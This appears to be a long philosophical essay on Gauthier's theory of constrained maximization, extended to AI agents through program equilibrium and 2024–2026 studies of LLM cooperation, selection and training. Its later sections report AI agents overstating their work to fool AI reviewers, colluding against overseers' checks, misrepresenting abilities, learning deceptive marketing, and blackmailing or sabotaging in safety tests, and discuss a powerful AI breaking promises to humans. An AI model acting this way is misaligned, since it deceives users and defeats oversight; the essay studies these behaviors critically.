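Gauthier hoped to show that rational people would have little use for threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The farmer nearer the road needs the lane whether or not his neighbor helps, so the neighbor decides to stop helping. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. Suppose sharing the work is worth 2 to him, doing it all himself 1, and having no usable lane 0. If the threat works, he gets 2, but if it fails and he carries it out, he gets 0 instead of the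 1 he would have had without it.

So the person making the threat should not carry it out by Gauthier's test, and if he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make it. A farmer who promises to return his neighbor's help has to keep the promise only after it has won him that help, whereas someone who makes a threat has to act on it only after it has failed, when he can see that making it was a mistake. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence as rational, but he now conceded that this defense went too far.

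However, Gauthier also allows for policies, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. The firm may benefit overall even if it sometimes loses by retaliating. Suppose the farmer's threats have worked four times, gaining him 1 each time, and the fifth fails. Carrying it out loses him 1, but he is still 3 better off than if he had never made threats, so carrying it out now passes the test. The test still rules out what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where a single failure would outweigh everything the policy could gain. But ordinary extortion can easily pass, since a racketeer who has to burn down one shop in twenty may still do much better than if he had never threatened anyone.

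Parfit found a similar problem for people who resist threats. Suppose the islander who ignores threats would have died long ago without that disposition. Even if he now refuses to hand over the coconut and dies, he will have lived longer than he would have without the disposition. He should therefore refuse under a test of overall benefit, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach.

Gauthier suggests that threat policies may be rational only against people who are not fully rational themselves. The rational response to a known threatener might be to ignore all threats, and then nobody would gain by making them. He had also given two reasons in *Morals by Agreement* for excluding threats from the bargain on which he bases morality. First, if the victim refused to comply, the threatener would not carry out the threat, because doing so would only make him worse off. Second, rational people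 would agree in advance not to threaten one another, because threats waste resources on both sides.

The first reason fits badly with the rest of his theory, in which rational people can commit themselves to acts they will later have reason to avoid. The 1994 test explains why threats might be different, but only for a threat that isn't part of a policy. The second reason works for two people who are equally able to threaten each other, since both do better if neither does. But someone who knows he is much stronger may do better by threatening. The weaker party's ability to commit to refusing bad terms doesn't settle the matter, because the stronger party can commit to offering nothing better. As in the ultimatum game, each gains if he is the only one committed.

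### Big and Little

In a thought experiment about Gauthier's theory, there are two men, Big and Little, and Big is vastly stronger. Each can create one happy day for himself or give two to the other, which is a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive, and if he cares only about himself, he will.

Big can do this and still be a constrained maximizer. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent can get 3 only if its partner cooperates, but Big can get 3 whatever Little does. Since he would have 3 without any agreement, one that gives him 2 doesn't benefit him, and Gauthier's definition doesn't require him to keep it. To be safe, Little would have to offer him more than three days. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. If Little had nothing to offer, Big would burn him for anything more than the one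 day he could create for himself.

Constrained maximization also gives less protection to people who are bad at detecting deceit. In the trust game, a first player who can't tell constrained agents from maximizers will trust both equally often, so the second player gains nothing by being constrained toward that person. On this view, a skilled con artist has fewer obligations than a clumsy one, and a trusting child has weaker claims than a suspicious adult. Animals, people with severe disabilities and future generations may have no claims at all, since they can offer little or nothing in return.

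Gauthier's main protection against exploitation is a rule he calls the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke. Under this rule, people must not have improved their own position before bargaining by worsening anyone else's. Gauthier judges whether someone is better or worse off by comparing their position with how they would have fared if the other person had been absent. He allows people to worsen someone else's position when that is the only way to avoid worsening their own.

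Suppose Big and Little are stranded on an island that grows 10 units of fruit. Big takes all the fruit, then beats Little until Little grows 5 more for him. Later he offers to stop the beatings if Little will work willingly. Both would gain, so without the proviso this could count as a fair bargain. Under the proviso, Little can refuse and hold out for the terms he could have expected if Big had never beaten him. Big may still keep the 10 units, because he would have had them if he had been alone. More strangely, if the island would have grown 20 units for Big alone, the proviso might permit even the beatings, since he would only be making up for what he had lost through Little's presence.

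The proviso doesn't save Little from being burned, because it applies only among people who intend to cooperate, and Big has no reason to cooperate. Even on the island, it is unclear why Big should accept it. Gauthier grants that when the proviso would leave the stronger party with nothing to gain from a deal, the weaker party does better to give in. He also says his argument for the proviso assumes the parties are equally rational, and that one side's superior technology undermines this assumption. On his own premises, then, the proviso is reasonable between rough equals, who can each refuse to reward coercion, but has little support where one side is much weaker and people need it most.

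Gauthier also argues that people who benefit from a fair arrangement come to feel real concern for the others in it, especially if they do something together that none of them could do alone, such as playing in an orchestra. This would partly answer the complaint that his theory gives the wrong reasons for behaving well. According to the theory, someone who beats up a sleeping homeless man for fun and gets away with it has made a mistake about his own long-run advantage. A person who had learned to care about others would see that the harm to the victim is what matters.

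This is a plausible claim about human psychology, but Gauthier's premises don't imply that a rational agent will develop such concern. This concern also arises among people who already cooperate, so it comes too late to help Little.

Little would be safer if he had a powerful friend. If Big gives up one day by cooperating with Little instead of burning him, a friend whose help is worth more than one day to Big could protect Little by helping Big only if Little is safe. This reply relies only on Gauthier's premises, but it leaves Little dependent on the friend's affection.

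Frank's theory offers the weak more protection, because feelings can extend to people who can't repay us. Someone whose sympathy keeps him from cheating his partners may also be unable to burn Little, just as Frank's traveler tips a waiter she will never see again. But natural selection could also favor a narrower sympathy. In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, agents became generous to their own group while giving less and less to outsiders.

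This narrowing might not happen, because people judge potential partners partly by how they treat others. In experiments by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, participants preferred partners who refused to sacrifice an innocent person, even to save several others. If Big's other partners feel the same way and find out that he burned Little, he may lose more than the extra day is worth to him.

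## Whether AI agents can show partners what they will do

Gauthier's argument depends on constrained agents recognizing one another far more reliably than strangers do after talking for half an hour. AI agents might manage this, because they consist of code and data that others can copy, inspect and test. The clearest case is a game between two computer programs, each of which can read the other's code before it acts.

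### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's games, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. Tennenholtz's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers must each decide whether to open their disk space to public use.

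Suppose Rose and Bill trade their caps in this way, and each submits a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and keeps otherwise. The texts match, so both programs give and each player gets 2. If Bill instead submits a program that always keeps, the texts differ, so Rose's program keeps too and Bill gets 1. No other program with a different text would get him more than 1, because Rose's program would still keep. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

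For these programs, Gauthier's *p* is 100% and *q* is zero, so constraint is the better disposition even if few others share it. The program also can't reconsider at the last moment, as a person who has only made a resolution can. But both points depend on the computer running the program that Bill showed Rose. If he could show one program and run another, he could fake constraint perfectly. So the players still rely on an outside party, whoever runs the programs.

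Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if everyone else tried to hold it down. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. The folk theorem gives much the same range for repeated games, and the range includes unfair bargains. For example, two matching programs could have Rose always give and Bill give only 60% of the time. Rose would still get more than 1, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Two programs that always keep are also an equilibrium.

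### Programs that don't have to match

Exact matching can fail over trivial differences in code. If Bill adds a space or renames a variable, his program still follows the same rule, but it no longer matches Rose's, so both programs keep. If ten versions of the program are equally common, each version meets a copy of itself only a tenth of the time and averages 1.1 instead of 2.

One repair is to look for a proof instead of a match. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". This program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with simple programs that cooperate with everyone,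 whereas Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would exploit them.

Predicting what two copies of DupocBot will do is harder. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other's choice depends on what it can prove about the first. In Mintoff's objection to Gauthier, Rose and Bill could get stuck in the same way, each waiting for a reason to give.

The code alone shows that if there is a proof that both copies cooperate, each copy will find it and both will cooperate. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof does exist, and two copies that search for long enough will find it and cooperate.

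Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead of proof. If two programs each simulated the other to predict its move, every simulation would start another and neither program would finish. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with some small probability. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. If that probability is 5%, two copies always cooperate, after about 20 nested simulations on average, while a program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.1 against it.

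Neither repair works for every program, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. DupocBot defects against any program that is too complicated for it to analyze, even one that would have cooperated. An agent therefore has a reason to keep its code simple if it wants partners like DupocBot to cooperate with it.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other, which resembles Gauthier's translucency. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when the more successful programs spread. They treat this as a danger as much as a benefit. If developers use one AI agent to check another's work, agents that know enough about each other might collude against the people who rely on the check.

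### Why a neural network is harder to read

Most current AI agents are built on large language models, which are neural networks. A network's behavior comes from a huge number of numerical weights set by training, none of which is an instruction such as "cooperate if the other program does". In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that one network can't usefully take another's weights as input because there are too many of them and they have no fixed meaning, since very different sets of weights can produce the same behavior.

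Two agents could still check whether their weights are identical, but they would also have to compare their instructions, because a model's behavior depends on both. Agents that work for different people will rarely have the same instructions, and a model told to bargain hard may behave quite differently from a copy given different instructions.

Lin and colleagues propose having the model write a program that plays in its place, so the partner reads the program rather than the network. They suggest also using language models to read the programs, because a model can often work out what a program does without a formal proof, even when a variable has been renamed.

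### Language models that write visible programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can read strategies accurately. Models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names. When they also replaced all the remaining names in the code with meaningless strings, it was right 84% of the time. Models made more mistakes on programs that acted partly at random.

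This is far better than people do with one another. If the model was equally accurate on cooperative and uncooperative programs, 88% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 54, compared with 2.19 for people predicting strangers. If constrained agents could recognize each other this well, and two of them cooperated only when each recognized the other, *p* would be 77%, *q* would be 12%, and *p*/*q* would be about 6.5. Constraint would then be the better disposition once about 18% of the population had it. However, the people who wrote these programs had no reason to disguise uncooperative ones, unlike an agent that gains from looking cooperative.

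Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds. Before writing it, an agent could read the other's previous program, and the programs could read each other during play.

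The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Only they often wrote code designed mainly to mislead, but the cooperative agents wrote defenses and lost only moderately. The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful type spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were each stable. In the other game, two players moved around a grid collecting colored coins, and each lost points when the other took a coin of its color. There, agents that simply maximized their payoff replaced both other types.

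Repetition probably explains more of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma than visible code does. The programs relied most on reading each other's code in the first stage. After that, the agents moved toward versions of tit for tat, which don't need to read the partner's code. The results therefore provide little evidence about a one-shot game, where Gauthier's argument matters most.

A visible program also commits a model only while the program is running. Between stages, each agent could write a new one, and nobody could read the network that would write it. A partner therefore learns little from the program about what the agent will do next year.

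### Cooperation with a similar partner

Agents can also learn how similar they are without reading each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and gave them a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

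The other three were less predictable. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, though it cooperated slightly more often at high scores.

The six models' choices roughly matched the argument from similarity, under which a player should cooperate if the chance that both make the same choice is above 75%. Many models reasoned slightly differently, assuming that a partner who didn't copy them would defect. Cooperating is then worth twice the score and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is a score of 50%. Kundu and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs and hardly ever about the welfare of both players.

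These models were therefore maximizing, so in the trust game they would still take the 3 once they had the resource. People would gain even less from this kind of cooperation, because an AI agent has little reason to think a human's choice will mirror its own.

The models were also bad at telling whether a score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores too. DeepSeek and Gemma identified them as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A faker could exploit such a model just by reporting a high score, without imitating a cooperative disposition. People can be just as credulous, and tend to be more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

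Genuine similarity scores had mixed effects. The researchers measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on various tests, then showed them the result before they played. Models shown scores from tests of moral judgment or personality achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Those shown scores from a very hard academic exam, on which the models agreed much less, achieved only 2%. When the models instead judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers or explanations, they achieved between 40% and 80%.

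### When someone else enforces the deal

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting self-interested models to cooperate. They tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and a version of the trust game in which both players choose at once. They told every model to maximize its own points, and tried four arrangements:

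- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did recently. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

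For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on which proposal to use. The researchers then simulated evolution under mediation, contracts and repetition, starting with equal shares of the six models and letting the more successful ones spread. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | Average payoff at first | Average payoff after evolution |
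|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A simple example shows why contracts worked so well. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5. If Rose gives her cap, Bill gets 2 by giving his and 1.5 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 1.5 by giving, because she has to compensate him, and 1 by keeping. Giving is better for him either way, as it would be with any payment above 1. If Bill instead felt guilt of 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator, he would give only if he was more than two thirds sure that Rose would, because his guilt would not compensate him if she kept hers.

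A mediator can do for players what Gauthier hoped a constrained disposition would do. It can cooperate on behalf of two players who both use it, and defect on behalf of a player whose partner doesn't. Using the mediator is then at least as good for a player as defecting, whatever the partner does.

Reputation had a surprisingly weak effect on cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may not handle long histories well, which would also explain why extra information made results slightly worse.

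If models that play only for their own points can reach almost full cooperation with contracts, an inner disposition to cooperate seems to add little. Evolution in these simulations also didn't favor a conscience. GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time with no arrangement in place, died out. Its extinction doesn't count against Frank or Gauthier, because partners couldn't see its disposition before they chose.

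The contracts were also better than any real contract, because enforcement was automatic, every breach was detected, and the player at fault could always pay. If the injured party could prove a breach only one time in five, the payment would have to exceed 5 to deter a player who gains 1 by cheating, but a cheat has only 3 to pay. For observable exchanges between AI agents, such as buying computing time, contracts may be enough. They can't help with acts that nobody can observe, or with an agent too powerful for any court to punish.

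The contracts also did not ensure fairness. At first, the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice.

### A promise to someone much weaker

Kaarel's essay *Honorable AI* considers a case that no contract can cover. People would look for an AI of about human ability that could quickly become far more capable, and that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. They would offer it half the universe in return for preventing anyone from building other human-level AI for 1,000 years, while disturbing human life as little as possible. If it promised, they would release it.

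This is a trust game in which the first player can't recover from a mistake. Once the AI is free and has grown more powerful, it could keep everything, and people would be as helpless against it as Little was against Big. Unlike Little, people make the bargain while they still have something the AI wants, which is its freedom.

Kaarel argues that two traits would be enough to make the AI keep its word. First, it never lies. Second, if it could do something and wants to commit to doing it, it can turn itself into an agent that will, and it can tell whether it has succeeded. When people ask whether it will keep the bargain, it gets half the universe if it says yes and nothing if it says no. Because it never lies, it can say yes only if it will keep the bargain. It therefore commits itself, says yes, and later does what it promised.

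This can work even if the AI doesn't care about people and treats them well only because it promised to. It also doesn't have to accept every bargain. Kaarel thinks such an agent would consider which policy it would want others to know about, and would refuse an unfair deal to avoid giving anyone a reason to threaten it. For example, kidnappers would have more reason to target someone who always kept promises made at gunpoint.

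Gauthier's agents benefit from constraint only if others can read them to some extent. Kaarel's agent is supposed to be honorable even toward people who can't read it. A commenter on Kaarel's essay doubts that this is natural, since it seems more advantageous to be honest with those who can tell and deceive everyone else. The commenter would generally keep commitments to humans, but would see good reason to trick a species of aliens that ate its own babies. An agent that became more intelligent might likewise review its old promises to less intelligent beings and drop some of them.

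Kaarel replies that an agent benefits if it can truthfully say it will be honorable even to those who can't read it, because more of them will then make it offers. It could say this falsely, but if members of a society lied to each other about their policies, they would find it hard to think and plan together. Kaarel admits that an agent might be honest within its own community and still get away with lying to outsiders. This is a serious gap in the argument, because humans would be the outsiders.

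The AI might later drop its promises, but Kaarel thinks it might not need to become much more intelligent to do what people asked. The bargain could also limit how far the AI improves itself until the task is done.

Kaarel thinks minds like this are fairly common, but only compared with the alternatives. Suppose intelligent life evolved on many planets, and we picked one creature of human ability at random. Kaarel guesses that on at least one planet in 100, creatures are about as likely as humans to keep such a promise, and that at least 100 of the roughly 10 billion humans would keep one made to aliens. The chance of picking a creature that would keep the promise is then at least one in 10 billion. Kaarel thinks this is much higher than the chance that the creature would share human values or willingly accept correction from its creator.

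*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, takes the opposite view. It describes honor as a shortcut that suited human evolution but that AI training is unlikely to find. It adds that humans aren't perfectly honorable, and that keeping deals with strangers and foreigners is not universal across cultures. The last point doesn't affect Kaarel's estimate, which needs only 100 honorable people, but it is a reason to doubt that an honest society would extend its honesty to another species.

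The low estimate also makes honorable minds very hard to identify. Suppose a test passes every honorable mind and only one in a million of the others. If one mind in 10 billion is honorable, only about one in 10,000 of the minds that pass will be honorable. Kaarel recognizes that the test would have to be wrong less than once in 10 billion times, and that dishonorable minds would make the same promise. An AI that suspected people were looking for an honorable one would also have a reason to pretend to be honorable.

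Kaarel would look for evidence that a mind had thought carefully about promises in strange situations and had reached the right conclusions before it knew that anyone was watching. One such situation is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who is good at reading people finds a man stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if he will really pay once he is in town. Kaarel suspects that most people who are normally very honorable would not keep such a promise to aliens. Kaarel is not currently more than 90% sure that any particular person would make the promise and keep it, though some investigation might find such a person. If asked to make the promise, Kaarel would probably tell the aliens that someone else might be a better choice.

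Making even one honorable AI may be harder still. Kaarel expects that an AI trained on tests of integrity would probably learn to look honorable without being honorable when it mattered. The work the essay describes might take a century, and Kaarel doesn't think a company racing its competitors could do it.

Another commenter is more hopeful, because researchers can test AI systems in ways they can't test people. They can run the same model thousands of times, with no memory of earlier trials, in situations that no person will ever face, and check whether its behavior matches its stated predictions. This could provide much better evidence than half an hour of conversation. But the most important situation is one in which the AI could safely take everything, and researchers can't create a real one without running the risk that the test is meant to rule out.

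## Whether training and competition favor constrained AI agents

Frank thought natural selection had favored honest people because others preferred to deal with them. AI systems face selection too. Developers keep some versions of a model and abandon others, companies and users choose which systems to rely on, and agents may come to choose partners among themselves. If all these parties prefer systems that keep their word, selection should favor constrained AI agents, which pursue goals but reliably keep promises and follow rules even when breaking them would serve those goals.

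The case may be stronger for AI than for people, because copies of a model can share one reputation. Suppose an agent sells a service for the standard payoffs and can always expect 19 more deals with the same customer. Cheating once gains it 1. If the customer notices and leaves, the agent gets 1 instead of 2 from each of those deals, so it loses 19. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance that the customer notices is below 1 in 19, or about 5%. If 1,000 such customers would all leave once any of them noticed, that threshold would fall to 1 in 19,000.

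The same calculation also gives a reason to doubt that competition favors constrained agents. Customers drive out agents that cheat when someone is likely to notice, but not an agent that cheats only when the chance of being noticed is below the threshold, and that agent earns slightly more than one that never cheats. Like the faker's partners, customers see what an agent does but not why, so competition may spread only the appearance of constraint.

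Some AI agents already look more reliable than they are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that they had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings sometimes had little to do with real progress, partly because agents that cheated and overstated their work got less done.

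### Selection among agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether generosity would spread among copies of a language model if only the most successful survived. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit the giver only through reputation. Before deciding, a donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After the 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

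Cooperation rose substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation in those runs gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o gave slightly less over time in all five runs, and several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then collapsed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, as guilt did in the models of apology.

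In a later version of the experiment, donors could spend units to punish a recipient by taking away twice as many. This option helped Claude, which punished in less than 0.1% of encounters, but made Gemini much poorer because Gemini punished in 14% of them.

These results provide little evidence about constraint. Vallinder and Hughes instructed every agent to maximize its own final resources, and a straightforward maximizer will also be generous where others can see its record and reward it. The changes may not have come from selection either. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so each model may have tended to rewrite strategies in one direction. Vallinder and Hughes also never put different models in the same population, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude would have displaced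 GPT-4o or lost to it.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) recorded how five models played a game with copies of themselves and with one another. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if they contribute equally. If the pool falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability that the players know. The researchers then calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more.

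Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly its share. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round until the last round, then paid nothing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90%, and one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents. The pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target, so each Gemini agent has a 10% chance of keeping 20 units, an average of 2. The Qwen agent has the same chance of keeping 22, an average of 2.2. If it had paid the last 2 units, it would have kept 20 for certain. Withholding them makes it much worse off, but it still does better than the Gemini agents.

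When the whole population was one group of six, selection favored Qwen. At a 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30, agents could also copy members of other groups, including groups that had met their target. Gemini spread at moderate and high risk, while Qwen still spread at low risk. A population of only seven or eight agents was enough for the switch from Qwen to Gemini.

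*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) varied the size of the groups that played together. Copying high earners led to selfish behavior and low welfare in groups of 64. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the three games. Both studies suggest that selection favors cooperators more when it compares groups with one another, because an agent that damages its own group can still earn more than the group's other members.

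Gemini's behavior in the shared-pool game was more like a habit than like constrained maximization. It paid its full share even when the risk of catastrophe was zero and the payment could benefit nobody. When told that only its own payoff mattered, it paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid its full share at every other risk level tested. With partners who never paid, it gave an average of 13.6 units before the target was out of reach, whereas a constrained maximizer would have stopped sooner.

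### A market the agents knew nothing about

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their standing instructions, answered arithmetic problems. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged agents 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents could not strategize about selection, because they had no memory and nobody told them how the market worked or how they were doing.

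Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. The surviving instructions in the token-charging market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word." Selection was so strong that in eight of the ten runs every remaining agent descended from a single founder.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose to 67%, perhaps by chance or perhaps because rewording tends to produce more careful instructions. Either way, rewording alone can't explain the fall to 10%. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a neutral condition.

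The two markets match the two sides of the argument. Selection produced reliable agents in the market where every failure came to light. In the second market, where buyers paid for any answer, it produced useless ones, because agents that worked through the problem went bankrupt while those that guessed survived. None of the agents in that market set out to cheat. An agent can therefore come to let its customers down without any disposition to deceive them, and testing it for dishonest intentions would not reveal the problem.

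Most real buyers check some of the work they pay for. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't combine the two markets, but we can use their figures for a rough estimate. Agents in the accurate population wrote 443 tokens per answer and those in the inaccurate one wrote 160, so accuracy would cost an extra 283 units per answer. It would also reduce the chance of a wrong answer by 84 percentage points, saving an average of 420 units in fines if buyers checked everything. Accurate agents would earn more only if buyers checked over two thirds of the answers. If the fine were 5,000 units instead of 500, checking about 7% would be enough.

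### Training on what an audience prefers

Commercial success can also shape a model during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons for choosing them. Another model then checked the resulting texts for misleading claims.

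El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The table uses only the second method and pairs each gain with the change in misleading content for the same model.

| | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
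| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout, but one trained model's pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. Another put the number of dead at 80 in a post about a bombing that had killed at least 78 people. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric and more encouragement of harmful behavior. The only decrease in their ten comparisons was in Llama's disinformation on social media.

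The misleading content can't explain most of the success, though. In sales, Llama's share of wins rose 5.9 percentage points above an even split, while its share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, nearly all of the gain would have come from something else. By the same reasoning, deception accounts for at most about two fifths of the gain from Qwen's social media posts. A model that stuck to the facts could therefore probably have kept most of the gain, unless the checks missed a lot of subtle exaggeration. That is encouraging for constrained agents, but a small disadvantage can still matter if developers repeat this kind of training many times.

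Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou asked them which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and a buyer who has only the pitch can't tell that a detail is invented.

Agents can learn the same lesson even when the underlying model does not change. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

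### Training for good conduct directly

A developer who wants a constrained agent can try to train one instead of waiting for the market to produce it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train good conduct into Claude. The tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The paper compares several kinds of training by how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these tests afterward.

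| Further training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final revision | 19% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises, so they resembled the tests much less than the other examples did. They still worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the model trained on them also behaved best in a broader audit. Most of the improvement came from the final revision, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

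Training a model on dilemmas that resemble the tests can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes problems harder to detect without making them much rarer.

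Frank thought that people become honest by behaving honestly, for example by tipping at a restaurant in a distant city. Training these models only on examples of the desired behavior improved them little. They improved far more when the examples also gave reasons, and this improvement carried over to new situations. That is the best evidence here that the models acquired a disposition rather than learned how to respond to a particular test.

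Other findings differ on how far such training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt with a different model and different documents. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. In realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed good or bad AIs.

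Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good conduct can still end up with different values, depending on what text about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. A developer therefore can't assume that two models that give the same answers in training have the same disposition. Developers face this problem before release, just as customers face it with finished agents.

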